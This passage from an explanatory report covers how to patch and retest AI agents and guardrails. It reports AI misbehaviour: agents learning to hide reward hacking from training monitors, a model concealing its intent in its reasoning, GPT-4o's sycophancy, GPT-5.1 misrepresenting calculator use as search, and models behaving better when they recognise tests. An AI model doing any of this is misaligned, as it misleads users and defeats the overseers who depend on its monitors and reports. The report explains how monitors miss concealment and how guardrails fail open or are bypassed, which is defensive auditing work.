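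Before the patch, open cheating yields 1 − k and concealed cheating yields 1 − c − k. Concealment lowers the return by c and has no benefit, so the agent has no reason to conceal its cheating.

The patch then withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Open cheating keeps its reward with probability 1 − dₒ, so on average it pays 1 − dₒ − k. Concealed cheating pays 1 − dₖ − c − k. Subtracting the payoff for open cheating from the payoff for concealed cheating gives

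(1 − dₖ − c − k) − (1 − dₒ − k) = dₒ − dₖ − c.

Concealed cheating therefore has a higher payoff than open cheating when dₒ − dₖ > c, that is, when concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than c, the payoff given up to conceal the cheating. In the example, concealment lowers that chance by 0.8 and c is 0.02, so concealed cheating is better by 0.78.

This condition only compares two ways of cheating. Whether the agent cheats at all depends on the payoffs of its other options.

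| Action | Before the patch | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| False report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Correct report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

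Under the penalty, honest work is the best choice on a task the agent knows it can solve, because it earns 0.95 and the next-best option earns 0.87. On a task the agent knows is unsolvable, honest work earns nothing, so concealed cheating is the best choice. To prevent that, the monitor would have to detect more than 1 − c − k, or 97%, of concealed cheating.

An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible may also cheat on tasks it could have solved. If w is the probability that the task is impossible, the expected reward for honest work is 0.95 × (1 − w). This falls below 0.87, the expected reward for concealment, once w exceeds about 0.084, or roughly one in twelve.

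If the agent can tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, it ends up cheating on all the unsolvable ones, which make up 30% of the total. The monitor catches a tenth of this cheating, so the developer sees the share of flagged episodes fall from 29% when the patch arrives to 3%. A penalty on top of the lost reward could deter the cheating, but it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor also flagged 5% of honest episodes. The developer cannot tell from the flags how much cheating the monitor misses, and so cannot use them to calculate the necessary penalty.

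### Two alternatives to the penalty

The developer can instead remove the reward for cheating, for instance by making the test files read-only and scoring the code on tests the agent never sees. Cheating then leaves the agent worse off, whether or not the monitor notices it. This is the most reliable remedy in Hochberg's model, but a developer can repair only the loopholes it knows about. If it learns of them from the monitor, the loopholes the monitor misses will remain.

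Rewarding honest reports gives the agent an alternative to cheating on an impossible task. In the example, a correct report earns 1.00, more than the 0.87 from concealed cheating. A false report on a solvable task earns only 0.80 on average because the developer checks a fifth of the reports. But concealment still earns the most when w is between about 0.084 and 0.35. Checking fewer reports, about 14%, would eliminate this range by making reports more attractive to an uncertain agent. The agent would then report every task it was not confident about, including some it could have solved.

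Hochberg's basic equations treat each kind of task separately. The patch was less reliable when he simulated a small neural network that used the same weights for all tasks. When he introduced the penalty and the report reward together, 50 of 100 such networks were still concealing their cheating after 8,000 training updates, compared with 4 of 100 when solvable and unsolvable tasks had separate networks. This is probably because most tasks were solvable, and training on those discouraged reports on unsolvable tasks too. The order of the patches also mattered, as 98 of 100 shared networks learned to report when the report reward came before the penalty.

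Hochberg compares his predictions with nine published experiments. In one, a language model penalised for cheating still cheated after prolonged training but no longer revealed its intent in its written reasoning. In another, where the cheating was blatant and easy to detect, a penalty prevented both the cheating and its spread to other misbehaviour. Both results fit Hochberg's model, but none of the experiments measured the costs and detection probabilities in the model's conditions.

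Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised coding models for signs of deception. Runs with stronger penalties less often produced code that passed the visible test but failed others. The gap between visible and other test results was large in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the strongest one, so penalties can clearly help. When a monitor flags fewer samples, an auditor should ask whether its flags influenced training, because the decline is much better evidence of improvement if they did not. Partly to avoid this problem, OpenAI leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, although it plans to reward honest reports of broken tasks after its July incident.

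### Checking with an independent monitor

Hochberg proposes testing whether a patch removed the cheating or hid it by comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that was not used in training or in choosing between versions of the model. Suppose the second monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating and the training monitor detects 10%. If concealed cheating occurs in 30% of episodes, the second monitor flags 18% of all episodes and the training monitor flags 3%, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the cheating has stopped, the expected difference is zero.

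With these numbers, an auditor needs about 50 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second monitor catches 30% of concealed cheating, the auditor needs about 190.

The calculation assumes that the two monitors detect open cheating equally often and that neither flags honest work. If the second monitor is more prone to false alarms, it will flag more episodes even when there is no cheating. The calculation also requires the second monitor to be better at detecting concealed cheating. A model that has learned to evade one monitor may evade a similar one, and the two would then agree while the cheating continued. They could also agree while cheating continued if the model detects that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour.

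Agreement between monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement, and even a real difference does not prove that the patch caused the concealment. An auditor could first calibrate both monitors on episodes people checked by hand, and choose monitors that use different evidence, such as the model's reasoning and its changes to files.

Hochberg's reanalysis of the 266 runs shows why the auditor should also test behaviour directly. The researchers had used probes, classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Hochberg found that in 75 of the 119 runs with a low probe score, the code's pass rate was over 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. He then ran the same outputs through the original model, whose internal activity training could not have changed, and applied the same probe. Of the 67 runs that scored low on both checks,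 33 still had the gap. Both scores came from one probe, so this did not test independent monitors, but an auditor who relied on both would have accepted many models that failed at the actual task.

### Where the contrast is weaker

Conventional software faults can also be hard to localise. In Wu's personal-assistant system, the failures that lasted longest arose between components, where no test ran. One component looked for a settings file in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth, so the component silently ran without its filter for five days. Its unit tests passed because the programmers had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption. A dependency graph of the code would not have helped, because the mistake was about the file's location on the machine.

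Wu first sorted his incidents by the job or file that had failed, but gave this up because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated places. Even when every line of code is readable, the location of a failure can be a poor guide to how much needs to be repaired.

Some failures that look like the model's fault also have an ordinary cause. All four of Wu's incidents with fabricated content began when error messages or other unsuitable text reached a model, which wrote something fluent about it, as models normally do. Wu's main repair after the invented crisis at an AI company did not involve retraining a model. An operator should look for such a cause first, because the repair is easier to inspect and its effects easier to trace.

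A guardrail outside the model has the same advantage. The retailer can change its refund cap without changing the model's weights, and Hochberg notes that output filters and isolation do not by themselves select for concealment. This holds only while nobody trains the model on the guardrail's verdicts. If the retailer's supplier penalises the model whenever the refund judge blocks its output, the judge becomes a training monitor, and a drop in blocks may mean that the model has become better at concealment.

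Blocking an action may also leave its cause in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that store memories, rules or skills for later use. It points out that operators cannot tell from a successful block whether they have repaired the cause, because stored information may influence the agent again. For example, the retailer's agent might save the stranger's bank account as the customer's preferred one. Even if the judge blocked today's refund, a different tool could use the saved account next month. The retest therefore has to include the memory and anything the agent derived from it.

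### How much to retest

The scope of a retest depends on what the patch can affect, which may be much more than the incident involved. A new underlying model puts every earlier test result in doubt, even if the operator's own text and code stay the same. When Ni and colleagues gave Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions to two models of different sizes, the larger model's pass rate rose from 27.7% to 48.3% and the smaller model's fell from 19.0% to 9.7%. Retesting everything after every change may be too expensive, but an operator that tests less should be able to explain why the patch could not affect the rest.

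| Patch | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | Code that calls the rule or uses its result | The tests selected by dependency analysis, and one complete run in the deployed system |
| Permissions or isolation | Any task that used the old access | The forbidden action by every known route, and ordinary tasks that need related access |
| Judge or classifier | All of its verdicts, including those unlike the incident | Its full set of dangerous and acceptable cases, with repeats, and what the agent does after a block |
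| Prompt line or other instructions | Any task in which the model reads the text | The incident and a broad set of ordinary tasks, several times with and without the new text |
| Training patch | Potentially anything the model does | All task and safety tests, unrelated subjects, prompts that resemble the incident or the training data, and a check with a monitor not used in training |
| New underlying model | Everything above that relies on the model | The full set for a training patch, and every prompt line and judge that uses the new model |

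## Regression testing a patch

A regression test is a test that an operator repeats after every change, to check that an old failure has not returned and that working behaviour has not broken. Suppose the invented retailer has rewritten the instructions of its refund judge so that it checks account numbers more strictly. A thorough regression test of this patch has seven steps:

1. Replay the incident's email many times, with the old judge and with the new one.
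2. Try harmful variants, such as the same instruction in other words, in another language or in a PDF.
3. Try harmless look-alikes, such as a customer who has closed an old account and properly asks for a refund to the new one.
4. Rerun the cases from all earlier incidents, together with a broad set of ordinary refunds.
5. Run the new judge on live traffic without letting it block anything, and compare its verdicts with those of the old judge.
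6. Release it for a small share of refunds, then for more.
7. Keep the old version ready so that staff can restore it.

The retailer starts with prepared cases because they cannot hurt a customer, then moves to live traffic because customers write things nobody thought to test. All seven steps assume the judge is running, so the retailer also needs sabotage tests to learn what happens when the judge is not running.

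### Replaying the incident

A replay recreates the situation just before the failure and runs the system again. The retailer needs the same email, order and customer record, but it cannot use the real payment service. Replay is harder for agents that make many tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), one run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of calls, so the company has a second language model imitate the tools. When that model could consult the original run, the code as it was then and a database of past tool responses, its simulated runs fooled a checker 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A checker that could only guess would be fooled 50% of the time.

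Even a faithful replay can give a different result each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that current testing tools offer little help in recording or controlling the random elements.

One clean replay therefore proves little. Suppose the patched system still pays the stranger in 5% of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is then 0.95ⁿ, which is still about 60% for ten runs and first falls below 5% at 59 runs. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the retailer would need 299 clean runs to reach the same threshold. In general, it needs about three divided by the failure rate. The result applies only to this email, and bounding the rate of failures that nobody has seen yet is harder.

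The retailer should also replay the email with the old version to see how often the agent follows the planted instruction. If it does so only one time in five, four replays in five will be clean whether or not the judge works. The retailer can test the judge separately by skipping the agent and submitting the bad refund directly.

Testers also need a rule for interpreting the pass rate from repeated runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for each test: pass, fail and inconclusive. A test is inconclusive when there are too few runs to distinguish a real decline from chance. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in a pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. By the standard sample-size formula, 100 runs are enough if the old version's pass rate is already known to be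 about 90%. If the tester must also measure the old rate, each version needs more than 200 runs.

With 50 scenarios, 100 runs each and a price of $5 to $15 per run, one regression test would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simpler agents are much cheaper to test, and Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227 in total. He also cut the number of runs by 78% with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. An operator with a small budget can use the same method but should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because it may otherwise be tempted to stop when the results look good.

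### Harmful variants and harmless look-alikes

A patch can be too narrow and miss a reworded attack, or too broad and block legitimate requests that look similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) collected confirmed failures of eight open models, applied repairs to five of the models, and measured both errors.

The researchers sent every model 15,314 harmful requests from public datasets and used a classifier to find the 6,380 answers that gave harmful help. A language model ranked these answers by how harmful they were. The researchers then reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50, which made 400 confirmed failures. The requests concern weapons, hacking, and crime, fraud or abuse. The failures need to be confirmed because there is nothing to repair if a model already refuses a request.

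For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbours of the original prompt. Nineteen keep the harmful intent: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its key words. The correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 harmful neighbours) that the patched model refuses. The preservation score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

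The researchers tested four repair methods on one small model from each of four developers. All four methods are forms of activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. CAST applies the same push only when the internal activity resembles the pattern for harmful prompts. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push from prompt to prompt, and AlphaSteer learns a push that should vanish on harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the correction score, then the preservation score, in percent.

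| Model | No repair | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

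Without any repair, the models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, although each set was built around a request that the model had answered. An operator that tests a repair with only one paraphrase may therefore see a refusal that the unrepaired model would also have given. A repair can also make the model refuse harmless prompts, as the AST column shows. On Gemma, AST raised refusals of harmful prompts to 87%, but the model then answered only 28% of the harmless ones. An operator that measured only the harmful prompts would have rated AST and AdaSteer as equally good on Gemma.

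A general test of the model might not reveal such damage. Canesse and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With CAST on the Llama model, the MMLU score fell by only 0.07 percentage points, while preservation of harmless neighbours fell by 26.3 points. With AlphaSteer on the Mistral model, MMLU fell by 10.3 points and preservation by only 3.4 points. An auditor therefore needs both a general test and a test of harmless neighbours.

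AlphaSteer on the Llama model rarely refused harmless prompts because of their words, but it often refused those that shared the structure of a harmful request, which helps to explain what went wrong. For the retailer, a comparable fault would be a judge that blocks every email with an account number in its second paragraph.

The measured damage depends partly on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, average scores hardly changed for most methods, but CAST's preservation score on the Llama model fell from 70.8% to 60.6%. The scores count only refusals, so an incoherent answer to a harmless question is scored as preserved. The classifier that detected refusals agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 checked answers. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly flagged other answers as refusals, so the preservation scores are slightly too high.

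Results for one model may not carry over to another. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AST preserved 94.5% of harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, roughly the reverse of their ranking on the small models. PatchBench covers only activation steering, so its percentages do not apply to prompt lines or judges. An auditor can still use its design to test any patch, and 29 neighbours per incident is a modest number to write and check.

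### Counting what flips

Rerunning old cases produces two lists of results, one for each version. Comparing the two averages wastes information because both versions faced the same cases. Suppose the retailer runs both judges on 400 difficult refund requests with known right answers:

| | New judge right | New judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 330 | 26 |
| Old judge wrong | 12 | 32 |

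The old judge was right on 356 requests (89.0%) and the new one on 342 (85.5%). If the retailer treated these as two separate samples, it would calculate a probability of about 7% that the new judge would look this much worse by chance alone, and might ignore the difference.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the cases that flipped. If the judges were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

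(b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 12)² / 38 ≈ 5.2.

This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that checks only whether the new model is worse. In the example, the chance of at least 26 losses in 38 fair coin tosses is about 1.7%, so the retailer has good evidence that the new judge makes more errors on requests like these.

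The number of answers that flip between right and wrong is, by itself, weak evidence of whether a change made a model worse. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran an unchanged model twice on some 25,000 questions with deliberate randomness switched off. Rounding errors still flipped 1.3% of the answers, and moving the model to different hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. They then tried two ways of running the model with less precise numbers, which saves money. One flipped 8.7% of answers without measurably reducing accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and clearly reduced accuracy, by 0.8 percentage points.

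*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and does not show how much a repeated run would differ. The retailer should therefore repeat the whole comparison and rerun the 26 losses several times with each judge to see which are real.

The test also gives every flip the same weight. If the 12 gains are all thefts that the old judge let through, and the 26 losses are all honest customers whose refunds now wait for a member of staff, the retailer may still want the new judge, so it should count harmful and harmless cases separately. With fewer than five flips, even this one-sided version cannot reach the 5% threshold. The retailer should still find an explanation for even one confirmed theft that the old judge would have stopped.

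Rerunning only the cases that are likely to break would take less work than rerunning them all. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to predict "negative flips", answers that an old model got right and its successor gets wrong. These occur even when the new model is better on average. In one example, the old model named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new one named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu compared several signals on six updates of fairly small open models, including the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. No signal was best for every task and update.

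Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that never flip when the same model answers them repeatedly with some randomness. This almost halved one large test and kept most of the flips. The method suits an operator that compares many similar changes, but a patch that makes a judge stricter may break the stable cases that were dropped.

### A gate that replays old cases automatically

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a running system with this kind of comparison built in. When the agent fails at a task, it writes itself a new rule. A program outside the agent's control then decides whether to keep the rule.

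The program replays up to three sessions in which a similar failure occurred and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had worked. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and called the right tools. The program keeps a rule only if the measure it targets rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

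Over 16 runs on three benchmarks, 420 rules were accepted after replay and 383 were rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved results on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that worked before. An operator who replayed only the incident would have kept all 211. Ni and colleagues had found the same danger in a spreadsheet agent, where one edit broke 20 more tasks than it repaired.

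Some of the 211 may be false alarms, because the agent's behaviour is random and a fall of 0.05 on one of several measures in one of five sessions could easily be chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. The count of 211 may also be too low, because the program checks at most two protected sessions and does not choose those most relevant to the new rule. The researchers assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the check.

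When replay was impossible, the program checked whether the old failure recurred in the next three sessions and did not test any protected cases. On the benchmark where it relied entirely on this method, it rejected no patches. An auditor who sees a high acceptance rate should ask which kind of test produced it.

The system also periodically replays its stored failure cases with all current rules in force, as the retailer would in its fourth step. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from slightly better than an unmodified agent to slightly worse. Every rule had passed its own test, and the replay missed the decline because it was small and spread over many tasks. The replay covered only stored failures and looked for larger drops in single cases.

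### Overfitting and hidden tests

The operator knows the test cases, so if it revises a patch until every replay passes, the patch may fit the replays and little else. This overfitting can happen without any intent to cheat. Anthropic's training against blackmail had this effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Teams usually hide some test cases from whoever writes the patch. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for a judge that decides whether a message fits the job of a particular customer-facing agent. Before anyone changes the judge's instructions, the team divides its examples into a discovery set, used to find possible changes, and held-out sets, used to decide whether to accept them. Near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign always go in the same set, because a patch fitted to a discovery example could otherwise pass when tested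 on a paraphrase of it.

A new version of the judge must meet a preset threshold on each of three test sets. The golden set contains clear cases that the judge should never get wrong. The adversarial set contains attacks and borderline cases, and the production set is a sample of live traffic. If the retailer combined the three sets, thousands of easy refunds could hide a failure on a few dozen attacks.

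Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, because an operator that revises a patch after seeing its score learns something about the hidden cases. An auditor can slow this down by reporting scores without the cases, limiting the number of attempts, and replacing cases that the operator has learned about. New incidents are useful replacements because they could not have influenced a patch written before they happened. The hidden set also has to be large enough, since a patch that fails 5% of the time would still pass all of 20 hidden cases about 36% of the time.

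### Shadow mode, staged release and rollback

In shadow mode, a new version processes live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Uber runs each new version of its judge this way on a sample of traffic and compares its verdicts with those of the active version. Pal and colleagues warn against treating disagreements as errors. If the retailer's new judge would have blocked 60 refunds that the old one allowed, those refunds could all be thefts, all be honest claims, or be a mixture. The comparison also misses every case that both judges get wrong.

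Uber has a stronger model label interactions without access to the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The company reports that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable messages, and that its false-allow rate is below 2%. On Uber's own benchmark, which includes many deliberately difficult cases, the best version had a false-block rate of 3.6% and a miss rate of 4.7%.

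Shadow mode works well for a judge because a judge only outputs a verdict. It is less suited to a new version of the agent, because once the shadow agent writes something different from what the live agent sent, the customer's real reply no longer fits the conversation.

After shadow mode, Uber lets the new version block messages in a limited rollout, and a person must approve every activation. The team uses one frozen snapshot of the judge's instructions from shadow mode to full release, so it ships the version it tested. If something goes wrong, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

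A staged release limits harm only if staff can notice the harm before the next stage. The retailer learned of the stolen refund in June after nine days, when the customer wrote in, so a two-day trial on 5% of refunds would have shown no problem. The daily list of refunds to unfamiliar accounts would shorten that delay and make a short trial more informative.

Rolling back to the old judge restores the weakness that the patch was meant to remove, so the retailer should keep the €200 cap in place whichever judge is running. Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as making payments or saving a bank account.

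### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

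OpenAI's prepared tests of the new model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not checking for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable test results over the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

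The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The two-day staged release gave it little time to learn anything, but because it still had an older version, it did not have to train a fix first.

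OpenAI then made behaviour problems, including hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and problems of personality, a reason to block a release. The company committed to blocking a launch on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat. Blocking a launch on testers' judgement is more useful for problems that nobody has identified yet, provided that managers are willing to do so when A/B results are good.

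### Replaying ordinary conversations before release

OpenAI has since added a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count various kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The method can run before the new model receives live traffic, unlike shadow mode. It also covers ordinary use, which an incident replay does not.

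The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its predictions with what happened after release. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly ten or more. Before release, the method would also have revealed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 repeatedly used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

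*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, both in the tools and in how answers were generated, and they expect to be able to reduce these differences.

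Realistic conversations are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time. If the retailer's replay always uses the same invented customer and order number, a model may recognise it as a test too.

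The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI presents it as a supplement to deliberate attacks on the model. It also regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it may miss a problem that builds up over many turns. Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, but OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, gave usable estimates. Their average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

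## Testing what happens when a guardrail itself fails

The retailer's regression tests compared two versions of the judge, but only while it was running. In production, the judge is a model on a supplier's server, and the payment service calls it over a network for every refund. A call will eventually fail, so the auditor needs to know what the payment service does with the waiting refund.

### How a guardrail stops protecting

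Suppose a planted instruction has led the agent to request a €150 refund to a stranger's account. The judge would normally block it. Apart from giving a wrong verdict, it could fail to do so in five ways:

- The judge gives no answer, because the supplier's server is down or too slow.
- The judge answers, but the payment service cannot read the answer. It expects "allow" or "block" and receives half a sentence.
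- The check runs but tests nothing. A programmer has renamed the account field, so the judge compares two blanks, which match.
- The refund takes a route that bypasses the judge, such as a tool for refunding many orders at once.
- The judge passes the case to a member of staff, but it is Sunday and nobody is watching the queue.

The payment service can detect a missing or unreadable answer, so the retailer can decide in advance how to handle one. A fail-open guardrail lets the action through when it cannot give a verdict, and the stranger receives €150. A fail-closed guardrail blocks the action, and the refund waits. A fail-operational system keeps running a reduced service that does not depend on the broken part. For example, a simple rule in code could pay refunds to the account that paid for the order and hold all others for staff.

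A fail-closed setting doesn't protect against an empty check or a bypass, because neither produces an error. An unattended queue is fail-open if the payment service automatically releases waiting cases after 24 hours.

### Defaults in current products

Makers of guardrail software have chosen different defaults for what happens when a guardrail fails. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describe filters that the companies offer with their hosted models. Mend's *Error handling* covers a library that programmers build into their own applications. Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which checks the prompts and tool calls of agents such as Claude Code. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* covers AISIX, a gateway that relays requests between applications and AI models.

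| Product | Default when a guardrail gives no verdict | How an operator can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, custom guardrails | Not stated; the examples block the request | A setting on each guardrail |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | The request completes without filtering | The application can look for an error message and discard the answer |
| Mend | The request continues | A strict mode raises an error, and the application can then block |
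| Cisco, DefenseClaw | The action continues | Separate settings for no answer and for an unreadable one |
| API7, AISIX | The gateway blocks the request, since version 0.11.0 | A setting on each guardrail |

Mend calls its default setting "fail-safe", which can mislead because the setting lets unchecked content continue when a check hits an error. The library marks the result as a failed execution but also records that no enforcement took place, because it does not count an error as a violation. An application that reads only the enforcement field will therefore treat a crashed check as one that found no violation. Azure OpenAI carries a similar risk. According to Microsoft, when the filter does not run, the response still has the ordinary success code, and only an error message inside the response shows that it was not filtered.

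Cisco recommends leaving both settings open on developers' laptops, because it considers a blocked tool worse than a brief gap in inspection. For strict production systems with a single customer, it recommends failing closed on unreadable answers only. It recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers and cannot miss an inspection. If the retailer followed the advice for strict production, its refunds would still go through unchecked whenever the checking service was down. DefenseClaw also has older settings that default to "closed" but don't affect these checks, so an auditor who read the configuration without running a test could wrongly conclude that the checks fail closed.

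An upgrade can change how a guardrail handles failures even if nobody edits its configuration file. Before version 0.11.0 of AISIX, a guardrail that omitted the fail-open setting let requests through when it could not reach its outside service, but now it blocks them. The setting previously had no effect on keyword and personal-data filters, so API7 warns that an old "fail open" on one of those filters may now let through content that the gateway cannot read.

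In AISIX, a request can also miss a guardrail when nothing is broken. Guardrails do not screen files that pass through the Files routes, and the usage records do not show this gap. A guardrail attached to one model does not run when the caller sends a request to a group that contains the model. Deleting a model can leave its guardrail unattached, which is a valid configuration but enforces nothing. API7 documents all these limits, so an auditor can test each one.

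Whether an action goes ahead after a guardrail fails can also depend on the error number the guardrail returns. Claude Code lets operators run their own scripts, called hooks, at set points in the agent's work, and each script reports its result as a number. An older version of Anthropic's documentation lists 2 as an error that blocks the action and other error numbers as non-blocking. A script that crashes will often return 1, so the action it should have checked would go ahead.

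### Breaking the guardrail on purpose

An auditor can read the documentation to learn what to expect, but has to test the retailer's own system to find out what it does. The auditor combines fault injection (deliberately causing a technical failure) with a sabotage test (deliberately committing the violation that the guardrail targets). The retailer should run these tests on a copy of its system with a dummy payment service.

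The test must use a refund that only the judge would stop, such as the €150 refund to a stranger. The €480 refund from the original incident is unsuitable because the €200 cap would block it even without the judge.

The auditor first submits the €150 refund and an ordinary one with everything working, and the judge should block the bad refund and allow the good one. The auditor then introduces one fault at a time and submits both again. If the retailer has chosen to fail closed, the results should look like this:

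| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Cut network traffic to the judge | Both refunds wait, the log gives the cause, and staff receive an alert |
| Delay | Hold the reply until after the time limit | The same, and a late "allow" does not cause a second payment |
| Malformed reply | Return nothing, half a reply, or a word other than "allow" or "block" | Both refunds wait in each case |
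| Missing check | Take the judge out of the path | The payment service refuses to pay without a verdict |
| Absent staff | Send a case to the queue at night | The refund waits, and a second person receives an alert |

Submitting the good refund as well shows how failing closed affects honest customers. The auditor should also repeat the tests on every route to the payment service, including the bulk refund tool. At the end, the auditor restores the judge and repeats the first test to confirm that the audit hasn't left a new fault in the system.

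Removing the judge also checks the retailer's regression tests. If they still pass without it, they were not testing the judge.

Wu requires a sabotage test for every new check in his personal-assistant system. In one such test, he sabotaged a new rule and its check still passed, which led him to discover the 67 checks that had run empty code for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but these 67 had their code in a field with a different name. The program found nothing to run, so it recorded a pass. Sabotage tests also exposed checks that searched the project for a certain piece of text and found it in their own code.

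Wu also tested the system with 16 destructive scenarios, ten based on known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. His checks detected all 16 only after he added new checks in response to the blind-spot tests.

### Failures that look like success

A check's failure can also be visible in one program but not in the next. In Wu's system, a summary counted checks with the status "fail" but ignored those with the status "error", so it showed every rule as holding even when some checks had crashed. The safeguard that let eight scripts skip validation after a bulk edit was also fail-open, and the syntax checker missed the mistake because it did not examine the embedded code.

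A language model can make a failure worse by turning an error into a believable report. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The invented crisis at an AI company was one of four such incidents. In another, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer.

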